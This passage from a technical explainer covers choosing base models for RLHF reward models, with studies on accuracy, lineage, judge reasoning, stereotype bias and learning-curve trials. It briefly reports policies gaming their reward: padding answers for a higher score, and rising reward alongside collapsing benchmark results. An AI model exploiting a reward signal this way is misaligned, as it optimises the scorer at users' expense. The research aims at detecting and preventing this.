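| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Both collections | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Both collections | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, repeated | Both collections | 71.9 | 55.7 | 55.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu only | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, repeated | Tulu only | 59.1 | 53.0 | 60.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu only | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |

Llama produced the more accurate reward model in every comparison, and the better one for best-of-16 sampling, but it was clearly worse for training a Tulu policy. The most accurate of the 17 reward models improved the policy by only 0.4 points, while the nine matched reward models improved it by an average of 6 points. The team repeated the Llama runs with a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting policy, and the gap remained.

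Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a pretrained checkpoint, so they differ only in post-training. The experiment couldn't include less closely related models, because PPO is awkward to run when the reward model and the policy tokenize text differently. The evidence therefore comes from three runs with a single mismatched base model. All three scored below all nine matched runs, which would happen in only 1 of 220 random orderings, but a quirk of this Llama model would produce the same pattern.

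At least one large project has successfully trained policies with a reward model from a different lineage. For Nemotron-Cascade, Wang and colleagues used a reward model built on Qwen2.5 72B Instruct to train policies that started from Qwen3, a separately pretrained generation. The 8-billion-parameter policy with both thinking and non-thinking modes rose from 70.0 to 90.1 on Arena-Hard. A Qwen3 reward model of the same size might have done better, but they didn't try one. Still, the result shows that a mismatch doesn't have to ruin training, at least when the reward model is much larger than the policy.

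Training with an accurate reward model can still make a policy worse at following instructions. The reward model in the same run scored 95.2 on RewardBench, but training with it lowered the policy's IFEval score from 70.8 to 50.1. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to training prompts that resembled IFEval's, combined with a reward model whose scoring could conflict with exact constraints such as a word limit.

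The prompts used to train a reward model can also differ from those used for PPO. The two reward models trained only on Skywork pairs had a Tulu base but had not been trained on the kind of prompts used for PPO. Their policies scored about two points lower on average than the matched ones. Wang and colleagues likewise found that prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data often made training unstable. They drew all their RLHF prompts from the reward model's preference data.

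Predicted accuracy is still a sensible basis for choosing a base model if a developer only wants best-of-N sampling. For policy training, it is safer to start with a base model from the policy's own lineage. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model instead of downloading the finished reward model. This reduces the candidates from dozens to perhaps three or four checkpoints, and the Tulu checkpoints showed that public benchmarks are least helpful for choosing from such a list.

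### Low accuracy is still a warning

In 2024, Frick and colleagues used human votes to test the link between a reward model's accuracy and its usefulness. They trained copies of one language model with different reward models and put the resulting models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce language models that did worse in the vote. This finding applies only to the top of the leaderboard, where scores are close together and some developers may have tuned their reward models for the test.

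In Wang and colleagues' work on Nemotron-Cascade, however, reward models with low RewardBench scores typically led to poor policies, although the highest-scoring one didn't always give the best policy. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with reward models of several sizes, the largest, with 72 billion parameters, gave the best Arena-Hard results after a correction for style. With the smallest, which had 7 billion, the policy tended to get higher reward scores by giving longer answers. That policy was also about 3% less accurate on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, while coding results differed by less than 1%.

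These two reward models are only about three points apart on RewardBench, a gap too small to suggest such different behaviour. Training with the smaller one was also less stable. It collapsed after 350 updates with one set of safeguards and after 950 with a fuller set, whereas training with the larger one worked well without them.

These results are compatible with those of Malik and colleagues. A reward model seems to need a minimum accuracy. Below it, training fails or does harm, and above it, other properties determine how good the policy becomes. Nobody has established what that minimum is, and it probably depends on the policy and on how long training lasts.

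### Right choices for the wrong reasons

One of those other properties is *why* a judge prefers an answer. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, compared two generative reward models, which write out their reasons before choosing between two answers. On three tests they were almost equally accurate:

| | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2, as pairs | Chatbot Arena votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, RRM-32B | 74.7 | 88.5 | 65.1 |
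| Accuracy, Qwen3 14B | 74.1 | 87.9 | 65.2 |
| Right choices with a wrong reason, RRM-32B | 59.0% | 36.7% | 62.4% |
| Right choices with a wrong reason, Qwen3 14B | 40.0% | 20.1% | 36.9% |

The researchers then used each judge to train a copy of Qwen3 8B. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The copy trained with Qwen3 14B as the judge kept improving on outside benchmarks, but the average score of the copy trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

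Lai and colleagues traced the difference to the reasons behind the judges' choices. In one of their examples, a user has frozen during a presentation. One answer is sympathetic and includes some advice as a bulleted list, and the other is a cold paragraph on the biology of anxiety. A judge that picks the first because of its bullet points is scored as correct, but a policy trained with that judge would learn to write bullet points.

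Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote the reference reasons and checked the judges' reasons against them. Across the judges that Lai and colleagues used for training, the correlation between accuracy and the final policy's average score was only 0.22 to 0.38, depending on the test. The correlation rose to 0.92 to 0.96 when they instead used the share of cases in which a judge got both the choice and the reason right.

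The contrast is less certain than it looks because the published correlations come from only seven judges. Without RRM-32B, the correlations for plain accuracy rise to between 0.65 and 0.81, and those for accuracy with sound reasons fall to between 0.81 and 0.92. One collapsed run therefore accounts for most of plain accuracy's apparent weakness as a predictor. Two of the remaining six judges had also been trained specifically to give sound reasons. The direct comparison still holds, in which two judges less than a point apart in accuracy produced very different policies.

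A scalar reward model gives no reasons, so nobody can check them in this way. It can still rely on the same superficial features.

### When a wrong score helps

An accuracy test counts every misranked answer as an equally bad error. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show mathematically that the effect of an error depends on the policy. In the simplest version of their model, training pushes each answer up or down at the rate

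push = probability of the answer × (its score − the policy's average score)

Suppose a policy can give three answers to a prompt. The correct scores are 1 for the best answer, 0.8 for a mediocre one and −1 for a bad one. The table shows the push on each answer when the reward model scores all three correctly, and when it wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1.

| Answer | Probability | Push with correct scores | Push with the error |
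|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.020 |
| Mediocre | 0.29 | 0.365 | −0.006 |
| Bad | 0.70 | −0.379 | −0.014 |

With correct scores, the mediocre answer gets 25 times as much push as the best one because the policy gives it more often. Soon the policy gives little else, and its average score is close to 0.8. The best answer is then very rare and scores only slightly above average, so its push is tiny. Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start. With the error, only the best answer gains, starting from the first step.

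Other errors do little or no harm. A wrong score below the policy's current average reward usually won't make an answer more likely, and a wrong score for an answer that the policy almost never gives has little effect. The clearly damaging errors are high scores for bad answers that the policy already gives fairly often. Even a middling score for such an answer can slow training.

The proofs assume a much simpler policy than a language model, with one prompt and exact calculations instead of samples. But the team saw the same kind of stalling when it trained Qwen3 1.7B to satisfy two constraints at once. If one constraint was much easier at the start, giving half marks for meeting either one could leave the policy stuck on the easy one. The policy learned both when it was rewarded only for meeting them together.

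Shang and colleagues then trained four small language models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, using 13 reward models chosen for their wide range of RewardBench 2 scores. They compared ordinary accuracy with a version that doesn't count a misranking as an error if every worse answer scores below the policy's average. The new version usually predicted the policy's improvement better, but its rank correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4 and was negative for some combinations of policy and measure. They mostly measured improvement by the score from another reward model, which stood in for human judgement, though the trends were similar when a GPT model judged the answers.

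If the policy determines which errors matter, no fixed accuracy score can rank reward models correctly for every policy. The same reward model could work well for training one starting model and poorly for training another.

### Two strong correlations can leave a weak one

Some public benchmarks correlate with reward-model accuracy at about 0.8, and accuracy correlates with best-of-16 results at 0.87. These two correlations don't guarantee that the benchmarks also predict best-of-16 results well.

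If x is the first correlation and y the second, the correlation between the first and last quantities can lie anywhere in the range

x × y ± √((1 − x²) × (1 − y²))

For correlations of 0.8 and 0.87, the product is 0.70 and the square root is 0.30, so the third correlation can be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.99. We can picture each variable as an arrow and each correlation as the cosine of the angle between two arrows. The first and second arrows are then 37° apart, and the second and third are 30° apart. If the second arrow lies between the other two, those two are 66° apart and their correlation is 0.40. If they both lie on the same side of the second, they are only 7° apart and their correlation is 0.99.

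The low end would apply if benchmarks mostly predicted the part of accuracy that doesn't matter for picking answers. The high end would apply if they captured something useful that the accuracy test misses, such as knowledge of subjects that RewardBench doesn't cover. If benchmarks are related to best-of-16 results only through accuracy, the correlation is the product of the two correlations, 0.70. With normally distributed scores, a developer using benchmarks would then choose the better of two base models about 75% of the time, compared with 63% if the correlation were 0.40.

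The second step is much weaker for policy training. This table keeps the first correlation at 0.8.

| Correlation of accuracy with usefulness | Possible correlation of benchmark with usefulness | If accuracy is the only link |
|---|---|---|
| 0.87 (best-of-16) | 0.40 to 0.99 | 0.70 |
| 0.4 (about the upper limit in Shang and colleagues' main tests) | −0.23 to 0.87 | 0.32 |
| 0 | −0.60 to 0.60 | 0 |

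Even these ranges are optimistic, because the formula requires all three quantities to be measured on the same models, and these were not. The 0.8 comes from 40 base models with regression training, scored on the first RewardBench. The 0.87 comes from 113 reward models, many of which share a base model, scored on RewardBench 2. The correlation between LLM benchmark scores and reward-model usefulness has to be measured directly, and none of these studies did so.

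### Values and biases behind the same score

A reward model's usefulness also depends on which responses it favours when a question has no right answer. *RewardBench* and its successor mostly exclude such questions, so two reward models with the same score can push a policy towards different values.

The base model is one source of the difference. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* had ten leading reward models score every word in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" For models built on Gemma, on average five of the ten top-scoring words were about communion, such as "Love" and "Harmony", and none were about agency. For models built on Llama, on average 3.7 were about communion and 2.3 were about agency, such as "Freedom" and "Opportunity".

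To see whether more preference data would remove the difference, the researchers trained reward models on Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. With 77,000 Skywork pairs, the gap narrowed for about the first third of training, then stopped shrinking. With a second dataset, they varied the amount from 13,000 to 106,000 pairs. The two models became close at roughly 100,000 pairs, but reward models built on Qwen still differed from both. Two reward models from another team kept a clear gap after more than 630,000 pairs, but their training method was designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text, which may have preserved its values too.

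HelpSteer2, the dataset behind the 40-model comparison, has only about ten thousand pairs. Reward models trained on so little data probably keep most of their base model's leanings. But the evidence comes mainly from one-word answers, and the researchers didn't train policies to see how far the leanings carry over.

Malik and colleagues also found that reward models tend to rank answers from their own base model slightly higher. This matters most when the candidates come from several language models, for example when a developer uses a reward model to select training examples. In best-of-N sampling from a single model, every candidate gets much the same advantage, so the ranking should change little. The effect on policy training is harder to predict, since the policy could raise its score by moving towards the style of the reward model's base model without giving better answers.

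An accuracy score can also hide social bias. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) gave reward models pairs of sentences from StereoSet, a test in which one sentence in each pair fits a stereotype and the other contradicts it. An item in this style might follow "Our neighbour's daughter is twelve" with either "She loves dolls" or "She loves engines". A reward model without this bias would prefer each kind of sentence about half the time.

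One popular reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B scores 92.8 on RewardBench and looks almost neutral overall, preferring the stereotype in 51% of pairs. But that figure combines opposite biases that nearly cancel out, since the model preferred the stereotype in 64% of pairs about gender and only 43% of pairs about race. Of 16 dedicated reward models, 12 significantly preferred gender stereotypes and none significantly preferred the reverse.

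Across 24 models with RewardBench scores, including some language models trained by DPO, those with higher scores showed less stereotyping on race (a rank correlation of 0.56) and religion (0.52). They showed more stereotyping on gender, but that correlation (−0.37) was not quite significant. The correlations for race and religion seem to reflect differences between base-model families. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez compared models only within the same family, both correlations fell to about zero. They conclude that the base-model family predicts stereotype avoidance better than benchmark rank does.

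A reward model can avoid stereotypes so strongly that it prefers irrelevant text. InternLM2-7B, the strongest avoider of the five reward models studied in detail, preferred an irrelevant sentence to a coherent but stereotypical one in 56% of pairs. Such a reward model might discard relevant answers when used for best-of-N sampling. InternLM2-7B's preference depended heavily on the wording of the prompt, though. When the prompt explicitly asked for a continuation of the text, InternLM2-7B chose the coherent sentence in most pairs, as the other four did, and its overall preference for anti-stereotypical sentences became a mild preference for stereotypes.

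## What can be measured more directly before choosing?

Developers can test base models more directly than public benchmarks do by asking them to judge answers before any reward-model training, or by training each one briefly on a small sample of preference pairs. Brief training is the better test because it measures the same thing as full training, only earlier. It can still mislead when one candidate starts ahead and then improves slowly. Asking models to judge before this training takes less compute, but a model that judges no better than chance may become accurate once trained.

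### Asking the untrained model to judge

The best evidence for this test comes from mathematics. RewardMATH gives a model one correct and nine incorrect solutions to each problem, so guessing would score 10%. *Confidence as a Reward* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. The models' RewardMATH scores correlated at 0.83 with their scores on MATH, which tests how well they solve math problems themselves.

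Du and colleagues had each model read a solution and recorded the average probability it gave to the tokens of the final answer, rather than asking it for a verdict. A solution whose final "4" gets a probability of 0.9 would rank above one whose final "6" gets 0.5. Ranking solutions this way is close to solving the problem, since a model that can work out the answer will usually give it a high probability. The strong correlation therefore partly follows from the test's design, and the confidence score may add little to a MATH score that is already public. With only eight models, the correlation's 95% confidence interval is also wide, from about 0.30 to 0.97.

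Asking for a verdict worked much less well than measuring confidence. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct scored 27.1% by confidence, 16.6% when asked whether each solution was correct, and 13.3% when asked to rate it out of five. It tended to give high ratings, and whole-number ratings left many ties. The same model scored 6.8% after the team trained it as a conventional reward model on its own correct and incorrect solutions. That training may have been poor, but the result shows that a reward model won't necessarily keep the ability that a confidence test measures in its base model.

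*JudgeBoard* (Bi, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) asked models directly whether another model's answer was right. Judging and problem-solving were again positively correlated on MATH, but two clear outliers, Qwen3 30B-A3B and Qwen3 32B, were very good judges and only average solvers. A developer who chose by MATH scores would have passed over the best judges. The solving scores came from the models' technical reports, where test conditions may differ.

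Weak judges mostly agreed with whatever answer they saw. On algebra questions, where about half the answers were wrong, Llama 3.1 8B was right 52% of the time but caught only 5% of the wrong answers. Prompt wording also affected the judges' ratings, which Bi and colleagues based on head-to-head comparisons. Llama 3.1 8B's algebra rating fell from 970 to 853 when the prompt described it as a "logical thinker", while Gemma 3 4B lost only 10 points with the same prompt. A ranking of untrained judges therefore partly depends on which models the prompt suits.

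### Poor judges can become good reward models

Results from another subject, privacy, show why a low score shouldn't rule out a candidate. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) asked people to compare pairs of messages that an AI agent might send for a user. The better message was the one that left out private details but kept everything the task needed. Three models predicted, before and after training on such judgements, whether people preferred the first message, the second or neither.

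| Model | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.31 |

Tamber and colleagues describe the untrained models as near chance. A developer who required, say, 60% accuracy before training would have rejected all three.

The best untrained judge became the best reward model, but with three models this would happen by chance one time in three. Qwen3 8B's five-point lead over Qwen3 4B disappeared after training. The test has only 200 pairs, so each accuracy has a standard error of about three points. The models were trained as generative reward models, and a scalar reward model might gain more or less from training.

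The untrained models seem to have been limited more by missing information about what people wanted than by an inability to apply it. When the prompt included people's comments on two other messages written for the same task, the untrained models gave better rewards than the trained reward models. This may explain the contrast with mathematics, where the right answer doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. An untrained model's judging is therefore most plausible as a guide to how well it will check correctness after reward-model training. To find out how good a guide it is, researchers would have to compare judging before and after that training across many base models. None of these three papers did this for scalar reward models.

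### Extrapolating a learning curve

A short trial avoids this problem because it includes some of the training. The developer trains each candidate as a reward model on a small part of the preference data and measures its loss on held-out pairs. Repeating this with different amounts of data gives a learning curve, which shows both the candidate's current performance and how fast it improves with more data.

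Suppose a candidate's loss is 0.56 after 2,500 pairs, 0.52 after 5,000 and 0.48 after 10,000. (A reward model that always gave both answers a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69.) Each doubling of the data cuts the loss by about 7%. Going from 10,000 to 80,000 pairs takes three more doublings, so the predicted loss is 0.48 × 0.93³, or about 0.39. This is equivalent to extending a straight line on a plot with logarithmic scales.

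The line may not start straight away, however. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law*, fine-tuned 30 models on between 200 and 1.6 million examples. With little data, the loss fell slowly at first and then more steeply, before settling into a nearly straight line. They fitted the whole curve with

loss = B / (P + Dᵝ) + E

Here D is the number of training examples, and P represents what the model learned about the task in pretraining. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited data, β sets the speed of learning, and B sets the scale.

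Suppose P is 100 and β is 0.5. Going from 100 to 400 examples raises the denominator from 110 to 120, so the part of the loss that training can remove falls by 8%. Going from 1 million to 4 million raises it from 1,100 to 2,100, and that part falls by 48%. Extrapolating from a trial that ends in the slow early phase would badly underestimate how much the model can still improve.

Lin and colleagues therefore start with the largest sample their budget allows and halve it repeatedly, training a fresh copy of the model each time. They fit a straight line to the results and stop when a new point falls clearly off it, since that point probably belongs to the slow phase. The next table shows how closely several predictors correlated with the models' performance after training on the full data.

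| Predictor | Instruction tuning | Translation | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance before training | −0.11 | 0.07 | −0.49 |
| Logarithm of parameter count | −0.21 | 0.36 | −0.24 |
| Trial on 1/512 of the data | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Extrapolation from at most 1/512 | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| Trial on 1/8 of the data | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Extrapolation from at most 1/8 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

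Performance on the task before training barely predicted performance afterwards, which is another reason to be wary of untrained judging. Trials were much better predictors, and extrapolating from their results was better still.

Extrapolation had a smaller advantage for choosing a single model. With an eighth of the data, the two methods selected almost equally good models for instruction tuning and equally good ones for translation. For summarisation, extrapolation selected the best model, while the plain trial selected one that performed 88% of the way from the worst to the best.

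Extrapolation also needs fairly little computation. A trial on an eighth of the data takes about an eighth as much as full training. The smaller runs, on 1/16, 1/32, 1/64 of the data and so on, together add less than another eighth.

The experiment used ordinary fine-tuning, mostly with older models such as GPT-2 and T5. The paper lists RLHF among the settings still to test. The datasets were also very large. An eighth of 1.6 million examples is about 200,000, which is more than many developers have for training a reward model.

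### Forecasts from the first steps of training

Some methods try to predict the result from the start of a single run. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) trained a model for 100 steps and recorded signals such as how fast the loss fell and how much the updates varied. It combined these with features of the training data, such as its size and repetitiveness. On 370 test runs, the typical error in the predicted final MMLU score was 1.5 points, and 95% of predictions were within three points.

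This accuracy required many completed runs. The main experiment used more than 1,300, all fine-tuning Qwen2.5 7B Instruct with different data and settings. A developer choosing among 20 base models would need far more compute to build such a predictor than to train all 20. For that developer, the more useful idea is that failures are often easier to predict than successes, because one serious defect can ruin a run. In an example by Luo and colleagues, skipping the runs their method predicts will fail reduces the compute for ten candidates from about 30 GPU-hours to 18.7.

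Predictors that learn from past runs may also fail on unfamiliar ones. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) compared methods that forecast a training run from its early part. One learned predictor's skill score fell from 0.79 to 0.28 when its training data no longer included runs from the same experiment as the test run. On fine-tuning runs, the best general language models scored 0.63 to 0.65 and the best curve-fitting method 0.55, so neither should be used to choose between two close candidates.

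### When the early leader falls behind

A short trial favours candidates that have already learned part of the task. In the clearest example for reward models, Nemotron-Cascade, Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA compared Qwen2.5 72B Instruct as a starting point with WorldPM, a model of the same size that had already learned preferences from forum votes.

WorldPM did better early in training, so a developer who had stopped both runs at that point would have chosen it. With more training, the ordinary model caught up and finished about a point ahead on RewardBench. About three-quarters of that gap came from Chat Hard, where the ordinary model scored 89.7 and WorldPM 86.4.

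The final difference is small and comes from one run of each model, so it could be partly chance. The safer conclusion is that WorldPM's early lead disappeared. The paper doesn't specify when this happened, but the whole run took only about 320 updates (one pass through 82,000 pairs in batches of 256).

The WorldPM experiments suggest why the lead was temporary. Wang and colleagues at Alibaba further trained their checkpoints on preference datasets of 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 examples. The earlier forum training helped most when there was little new data, with gains of over 10% on some tests. A short trial also uses little data. In the learning-curve formula, WorldPM probably starts with a high P, but the result depends more on E as the data grow.

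Similar reversals happen without preference pretraining. In experiments by Lin and colleagues, Cerebras-GPT 256M looked best among four models after about 10,000 examples, but LaMini-GPT 124M eventually overtook it. In Malik and colleagues' runs, Qwen's lead over Tulu almost disappeared with a second pass through the data.

Developers can reduce the risk by running trials of at least two lengths and checking whether the gap between candidates is closing. They should also find out which candidates have already had preference training, and be more suspicious if one of those leads early.

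### Giving every candidate the same training

Training on similar questions also distorts public benchmark scores. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried to remove this effect by fine-tuning 61 models on the same training data before testing them. They did this separately for each of 24 benchmarks, using that benchmark's training data. For each model and benchmark, they tried three learning rates and kept the checkpoint that did best on validation data.

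Kendall's tau measures how far two benchmarks agree on the ranking of models. It is the share of model pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in the opposite order. The average tau rose from 0.52 without the shared training to 0.76 with it. If we ignore ties, two benchmarks on average order 76% of model pairs the same way without the shared training and 88% with it. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

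This result supports using trials to choose a base model. If a model's performance after training on one task predicts its performance after training on others, even a trial on somewhat different preference data could be informative. But the 24 tasks were mostly multiple-choice tests and didn't include reward modelling. The ranking of reward models built on the same base models can also change with the preference data, so it is safer to run the trial on a sample of the data intended for the full run.

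The 61 models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, which makes it easier for rankings to agree. Zhang and colleagues found that a pretrained-only checkpoint's ability to predict ordinary text was a good guide to its performance after fine-tuning (average tau 0.78). But Zeng and colleagues found that next-token prediction did worse than guessing when all the models were the same size. For instruction-tuned models, the usual candidates for reward modelling, the average tau was only 0.51 even across the wide range of sizes.

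Many benchmarks no longer come with training data. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) replaces the fine-tuning with reinforcement learning that needs no training set. This also made the rankings on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, more similar. Reward-model developers already have preference data, so they can use the original fine-tuning method.

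### A staged choice among 20 candidates

A developer can combine the tests, using the free ones to reduce the number of candidates before any training starts. In an example with invented numbers, a developer has 20 candidates and 80,000 preference pairs, and fully training one candidate takes 100 GPU-hours, including the learning-rate search.

| Step | Candidates left | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Remove models of the wrong size or lineage | 12 | 0 |
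| Discard the weakest on relevant benchmarks | 5 | 0 |
| Run short trials on five | 2 | 109 |
| Fully train two | 1 | 200 |
| Total | | 309 |

The first step is to remove models that are too large to run and, if the reward model will train a policy, models from a different lineage. If only three or four related checkpoints remain, the developer should go straight to the trials.

The second step uses benchmarks that match the reward model's purpose, such as coding and mathematics benchmarks for a reward model that will score technical answers. This step could discard the best candidate. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 12 candidates would be among the top five by benchmark about 80% of the time when benchmark and reward-model scores have a correlation of 0.55, and over 90% of the time when the correlation is 0.8.

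The third step trains each of the five remaining candidates on 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 pairs. For each candidate, these runs use a total of 17,500 pairs, or 22% of the full dataset, so they take about 22 GPU-hours with the same learning-rate search. The table shows the loss on held-out pairs and a straight-line prediction of the loss for the full dataset.

| Candidate | 2,500 pairs | 5,000 pairs | 10,000 pairs | Predicted for 80,000 |
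|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.560 | 0.521 | 0.484 | 0.39 |
| B | 0.500 | 0.485 | 0.470 | 0.43 |
| C | 0.580 | 0.534 | 0.491 | 0.38 |
| D | 0.600 | 0.576 | 0.553 | 0.49 |
| E | 0.620 | 0.595 | 0.571 | 0.51 |

B has the lowest loss in every trial, but its loss falls by only 3% each time the number of training pairs doubles, while A's falls by 7% and C's by 8%. The predicted losses for A and C are too close to separate, because extrapolation magnifies errors. If chance made A's loss at 10,000 pairs 0.01 too high, its predicted loss would be about 0.02 too high. The developer therefore fully trains A and C and compares their accuracy on a separate test.

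The whole process takes 309 GPU-hours, about 15% of the 2,000 needed to train all 20 candidates. Most of the saving comes from the two steps that use no GPU time, which leave five candidates. Fully training those five would take 500 GPU-hours, so the trials save only another 191.

That extra saving may not justify the risk of dropping the best of the five, especially when the dataset is small. With 10,000 pairs, a trial on an eighth of the data would use 1,250 pairs, or about 20 updates in batches of 64. In the Bradley–Terry runs of the 40-model study, the learning rate was still rising after 20 updates.
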